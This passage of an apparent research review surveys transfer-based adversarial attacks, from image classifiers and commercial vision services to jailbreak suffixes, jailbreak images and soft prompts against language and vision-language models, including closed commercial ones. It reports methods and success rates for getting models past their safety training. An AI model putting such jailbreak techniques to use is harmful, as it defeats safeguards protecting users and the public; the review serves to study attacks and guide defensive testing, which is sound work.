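| Ordinary to ordinary | 71.43 | 33.21 |
| Defended to ordinary | 20.85 | 8.16 |
| Ordinary to defended | 2.54 | 1.70 |
| Defended to defended | 9.00 | 4.22 |

Both studies found that a defended surrogate is the better choice for attacking defended targets. Their results differ for ordinary targets, most likely because they set different limits on how much an attack could change each pixel. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large as Fenaux and colleagues did.

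Results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues fit this explanation. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, a higher rate than OPS achieved with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With a budget of 4/255, PGD on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. The surrogates differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

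A plausible mechanism is that heavy adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but less well aligned with ordinary networks, and alignment matters most when the budget is small. Robust models also rely on features that take larger changes to disturb. At a budget of 4/255, PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 itself only 32.2% of the time, and a robust ConvNeXt-B 14.2%.

A more elaborate attack seems to add little when the surrogate and target are both robust, because the two models already rely on similar features. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared where models are sensitive by using the input gradient to mark each pixel value as positive, negative or insensitive. The maps of robust classifiers resembled one another even across architectures, while those of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common with each other or with the robust ones. Between robust classifiers, PGD succeeded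 5.8% of the time on average, and the more elaborate OPS succeeded 5.9% of the time.

Those numbers are still small. The researchers warn that one breach exposes a whole family of defences, but at least at 4/255, this fits their purifiers much better than their robust classifiers. At 16/255, PGD's average among the robust classifiers rose to 37.2%.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks underestimated the danger to defended models by using only undefended surrogates. They modeled transfer attacks as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a surrogate, and the defender picks a defended or undefended target. Allowing defended surrogates increased the expected rise in error from 4.61 to 17.19 points on CIFAR-10 (3.73 times) and from 3.67 to about 7.9 points on ImageNet (2.15 times). The defended CIFAR-10 models still classified about 70% of the adversarial examples correctly.

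A surrogate's robustness didn't reliably predict how well its attacks transferred between defended CIFAR-10 models. Fenaux and colleagues ranked these models by their accuracy under direct attack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking and used it as a surrogate against all the others. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but a moderate relationship can't be ruled out either. Because the test included only defended models, its result is consistent with a large difference between defended and ordinary surrogates, and with the finding that light adversarial training of the surrogate works better than heavy training against ordinary targets.

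### Commercial services

Outside the laboratory, the attacker usually knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack on services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For object recognition, the researchers used 200 photographs from ten classes. They counted an image as misclassified if no label for the true class appeared above a confidence threshold, and as matched if the surrogate's wrong label did appear. The averages for ResNet surrogates were:

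| Service | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These figures apply to an attacker who picks a method at random, including weak ones. The researchers warn against using the figures to rank the services, because they tested few classes and matched the labels by hand. A service can also return both the right label and the wrong one, so an image could count as matched without being misclassified.

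As in laboratory studies, single-step attacks did better than iterative ones, with FGSM about 7 points ahead of PGD on misclassification. This may be partly because FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget. The overall length of the perturbation predicted transfer much better than the largest change to any pixel did.

Other earlier findings did not hold here. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates transfer better, but in this case a medium-depth ResNet could be a better surrogate than both shallower and deeper ones. No architecture was best in every case. Adversarially training the surrogate raised the misclassification of objects by only about one point, and it lowered attack success by about two points on a second task, classifying faces by gender.

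That last result may reflect the training recipe more than robust surrogates in general. In Zhang and colleagues' later attack on Alibaba's image-recognition service, light adversarial training clearly improved the surrogate. DRA did much better than PGD on Google Cloud Vision, which *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* also includes among its 11 defences. Operators can change their models without notice, so a success rate measured in 2022 may no longer hold for the same service.

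### What should a defender test?

Testing a defended model only with ordinary surrogates can make it look much more robust than it is. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, the defended CIFAR-10 models had an average error rate of 12.28% without an attack. The best attack from an ordinary surrogate raised it to 16.89%, but an attack from a defended surrogate raised it to 29.47%. Testing an ordinary model only with defended surrogates would be just as misleading, because attacks from ordinary surrogates increase its error far more.

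A test of a classifier's robustness to transfer attacks should use surrogates with no, light and heavy adversarial training, including at least one modern convolutional network and one transformer. An attacker needs only one surrogate that works, so the highest success rate matters more than the average. If the system being tested purifies its inputs, some surrogates should also include a strong purifier.

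Defenders should resize and crop saved image files the same way the deployed system does, and leave out images the system already misclassifies. Testing at both 4/255 and 16/255 would show whether an attack depends on a large perturbation. Targeted attacks need a separate test with several hundred steps.

Hiding whether a model is defended helps only a little. In Fenaux and colleagues' game, revealing this to the attacker increased the expected error by at most 1.04 points for any attack and made no difference in 7 of 18 cases.

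The settings used to train the target may matter more. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) report that a lower learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. They attribute this to the target being less smooth and its gradients aligning less well with those of the surrogates. Their mathematical argument is shaky. Their proposition states that the upper limit on transfer falls as the target's curvature rises, but in their formula more curvature raises the limit, which falls only if alignment drops enough to compensate. Moreover, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler targets with smaller gradients were harder to fool.

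Raising the learning rate improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%, so a model trained with a lower rate only to resist transfer attacks may become easier to break for anyone who can query it.

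## Do the same patterns hold for language and vision-language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply anyway. One kind of jailbreak adds a suffix, a short string of apparently meaningless tokens, to the request. An algorithm picks the suffix using a surrogate's gradients, so it can overfit the surrogate just as an image perturbation can.

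Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In the common adapter design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into the same form as the language model's token embeddings. Pixel values can change gradually while tokens can't, so an attacker can optimise an image more easily than a text suffix.

### Text sometimes transfers where images fail

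In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. The researchers had good reason to expect the images to transfer, because perturbations transfer between image classifiers, and suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed on open language models in 2023 had jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

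An image optimized against eight vision-language models at once jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as a single model required, but failed on every model outside the group. On classifiers, by contrast, Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks transferred much more often when optimized against four networks together.

Images did transfer between near-copies. When the target differed from the surrogate only by having extra training data, the image raised a score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate. Training the surrogate further also weakened the attack. By the third epoch, an image made after the first epoch scored about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. An image optimised on eight near-copies worked almost perfectly on a ninth, unless that model's projector had been trained in a separate first stage.

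Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom, but the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They estimate that a 20-token suffix has at most about $10^{100}$ possible values, while their images had about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. Yet perturbations of a 224 by 224 photograph with a budget of 16/255 often transfer between classifiers, even though they have up to 33 options for each pixel value, or about $10^{228{,}000}$ in total.

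A jailbreak also has to produce a particular kind of answer, which makes it more like a targeted attack than an untargeted one. Targeted attacks on classifiers hardly transferred either until researchers improved on plain PGD. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, which might have transferred.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got a similar result with Chameleon, a family of models that turn images into tokens and have no separate projector. Their best image jailbroke Chameleon-7B on 72.5% of 80 test requests but never worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, it succeeded on 10.0% of requests, only one request more than the 8.8% without an attack. Text suffixes succeeded at most 50.0% of the time on Chameleon-7B, but one succeeded 41.3% of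 the time on LLaVA. Text transfer was also inconsistent, since a suffix computed from twice as many training requests succeeded only 7.5% of the time.

Some of these images had overfitted to an approximation used in the attack. Converting an image into tokens involves a rounding step with no useful gradient, so Rando and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during the attack. With one version of the approximation, images made for individual requests succeeded 70.0% of the time while it was in place and 0.0% on the same model without it, so we can learn little from their failure on other models. Images made with a second version still worked 47.5% of the time on the unmodified Chameleon-7B, but they didn't transfer to other models either.

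### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the contrast by where the attack acts. A data-space attack changes the input, which all models receive in the same form, while a representation-space attack changes the numbers a model computes internally, which each model may arrange differently. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

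Their theoretical argument uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and outputs the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses a transformed representation and compensates in its weights:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

The outputs are identical for every input, so any change to $x$ does the same damage to both. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. For a limited length, the best $\delta$ on the first network points along $w$. When $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, the fraction of the damage that carries over is

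$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

$R$ is the gradient alignment between the two networks, measured at the representation instead of the input. For a random $Q$, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. This is about 0.012 for $H = 4{,}096$, a common value for language models. The chance that $|R|$ exceeds 0.1 is then less than three in a billion.

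The chance of a large $R$ falls exponentially with $H$, but the average size of $R$ shrinks only with the square root of $H$. Gupta and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the damage itself as falling exponentially.

The argument gives a clear reason for representation-space attacks to fail, but it guarantees that data-space attacks succeed by making the two networks compute the same function. Real networks differ, and many perturbations of their inputs fail to transfer. The argument also doesn't directly cover image jailbreaks, because changing an image's pixels is a data-space attack by the argument's own definition. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for a vision-language model, and that an image acts more like a disturbance of the language model's activations. This interpretation needs experimental support.

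### Testing the account

They began with ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of CIFAR-10 images reached the target class about as often on new networks as on the ones attacked, or slightly less often. Perturbations added to an internal layer did much worse on new networks, though the first layer was a partial exception. However, the image perturbations may have been very large. The smallest cap on their size was 0.25, which is four times the usual 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This could explain why transfer was so much better than in Katzir and Elovici's similar experiments.

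For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors fed straight into the model in place of tokens. They attacked eight models in three groups, with the models in each group sharing a representation size, and repeated every attack five times. The soft prompts hardly ever made another model's answers more harmful. This fits the theory but isn't surprising, because nothing makes a vector mean the same thing in separately trained models. The attacks were also unstable on the models they were made for.

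Gupta and colleagues next attacked the vision-language models on which images had failed, this time using only text. They computed text suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher when the target shared a language model with the pair attacked. Sharing an image encoder made little difference. So these models weren't generally resistant to transfer attacks, although the wide range shows that a shared input doesn't guarantee success.

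Representation-space attacks should transfer between models whose representations align. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, producing 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, often with no loss of success. The cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for these models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones.

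A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA compares how each model's representations of different inputs relate to one another, so rotating all of a model's representations leaves it unchanged. Two networks that differ by a random rotation therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, but the theory predicts that representation-space attacks will fail between them, which makes CKA a poor guide here.

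In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues skipped the image encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives. These attacks transferred between vision-language models, which suggests that the projector stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring. Schaeffer and colleagues' failure to transfer jailbreaks to the model with a differently trained projector also suggests this.

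But just after the projector, no two models represented ordinary images similarly, even though attacks at that point transferred. This may be because the comparison measured where the projectors put ordinary images, while transfer depends on how the language models respond to a change. Chameleon is also hard to explain, because its images failed to transfer even though it has no projector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that its image representations also differ between models, but they didn't test this.

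### Does similarity predict which jailbreaks transfer?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied text attacks on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. An attack's strength was its average score on the source model, and the attack counted as successful on the target model if its best score there was at least 0.5.

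To compare two models, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's representations. They measured similarity as the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either.

An attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. Strength was never a weak predictor for highly similar pairs, but how well it predicted success varied widely among less similar pairs. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

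The measure of prediction was the AUROC, the probability that an attack that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails. It doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. If only ten attacks work on a target and they are the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though almost no attacks transfer.

In a second, more direct test of transfer, Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless instructions, a process called distillation. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source then succeeded more often on the target. This was true of both the fixed collection and new attacks computed on the distilled model, even though the target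 had never supplied an answer to a harmful request.

That is good evidence that making two models more alike increases transfer. It is weaker evidence that the score measures the kind of similarity that matters for transfer, because similarity levelled off early in training and transfer didn't follow the same curve. Distillation requires queries to the target, so these are not pure transfer attacks, and neither were Papernot and colleagues' attacks on commercial classifiers.

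Representation similarity serves much the same purpose here as gradient alignment does for classifiers, but it is a less precise guide. No formula links neighbour similarity to the damage an attack does, and the measure describes harmless prompts rather than the directions an attack exploits. Like CKA, it also ignores rotations, so it is a reasonable measure for text attacks, where two models can react alike even if their internal coordinates differ, but a poor one for soft prompts.

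### What a successful suffix changes inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for quantities inside the models that correlate with attack success. For each of four models, they computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 trials per model. Most of their analysis therefore concerns transfer between requests on the same model.

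Three of their quantities use the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Refusal connectivity is how far a request points along this direction before the suffix is added. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activations in the opposite direction, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves them in other directions. The fourth quantity is the similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one.

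The table gives the change in the log-odds of success when each quantity, taken alone, rises by one standard deviation:

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

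A coefficient of 2.59 multiplies the odds by about 13. All the values are statistically significant except those for refusal connectivity, which is significant only on Vicuna. When the researchers put the first three quantities into one analysis, suffix push remained strongly positive on every model. Refusal connectivity became significantly negative on Qwen and Llama 2 as well as Vicuna, where it was the strongest factor, at −4.85. Orthogonal shift changed sign on Vicuna and Llama 2, so its separate effect is hard to interpret.

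Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficient was 1.34 for suffix push and −1.26 for refusal connectivity, much like the pattern within Qwen. In the other direction, too few suffixes worked for any effect to be significant.

Computing suffix push requires the activations of a model that has already received the suffix, so it describes how a suffix succeeds more than it predicts success. The researchers showed that it is more than a by-product by rewarding it while computing suffixes on Llama 3.2. The success rate across requests rose from 1.38% to 2.14%, but fell below the original rate when the reward was too large. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised success from 1.45% to 2.65%, though in a much smaller test. Rewording requests had a weaker effect. The correlation between the change in refusal connectivity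 and the change in success was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

### Image perturbations on current closed models

Perturbed images do transfer to commercial models when the aim is to change what the model sees in the picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered photographs within a budget of 16/255 so that five open surrogates represented each one like a different picture. They then asked closed models to describe the result. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o rated the description at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to the same model's description of the other picture. Each rate below covers 1,000 pairs of images:

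| Model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
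| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |

The last five rows are the better test because Jia and colleagues had already fixed their attack's settings when they tested those models in August 2026. They chose the settings by measuring success on the first six models, so those six were not entirely unseen.

These rates also depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a similarity threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, its own attack, the best in the comparison, succeeded 3.3% to 15.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, including reasoning versions of three of them.

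Both studies tested M-Attack, an older method, against GPT-5.4. Its success rate was 21.9% at the lower threshold and 0.3% at the higher one, but its average similarity was almost the same, at 0.255 and 0.268. Most of the gap in success rate evidently comes from the threshold. Many of these attacks get the right subject into the model's description without making the description closely match the other picture.

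Attacks on these models also show familiar signs of surrogate overfitting. In a smaller test on the first six models, Jia and colleagues' success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5% when they stopped varying the image's brightness and colour during the attack, which is consistent with the benefit of input transformations in attacks on classifiers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a 55.4% success rate when the surrogate matched the target's image encoder and 19.6% when the encoder was very different. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes weak transfer to attacks overfitting the surrogate because they rely only on its final layer.

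Making a model misdescribe an image is a different task from jailbreaking it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, but none of them had to break a safety rule. Image encoders probably share many features that distinguish pandas from dogs, so a perturbation can use these instead of features specific to the surrogate. A universal jailbreak image has to override the language model's training for many requests, and encoders may share no visual feature that does this.

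These results count against the general claim that image attacks behave like representation-space attacks. Gupta and colleagues' account fits best if we limit it to universal jailbreaks, and even their failure to transfer may not be permanent. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute earlier failures to overfitting a single surrogate and report better transfer with regularisation.

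### Has anyone tried score matching?

No published work appears to use score matching to reduce surrogate overfitting in language or vision-language models. The closest work is *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), which studies models that learn to match images with text. Like research on classifiers, it explains transfer by the alignment between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients. It then tries to correct the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate.

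Score matching doesn't work directly on text because tokens are discrete. It works on images, but DRA's gradient-matching loss needs a class label for each training image, and a vision-language model answers in open-ended text. An attacker could instead fine-tune a vision-language surrogate on images with captions and compute the loss for each token, as Qi and colleagues did for speech recognition.
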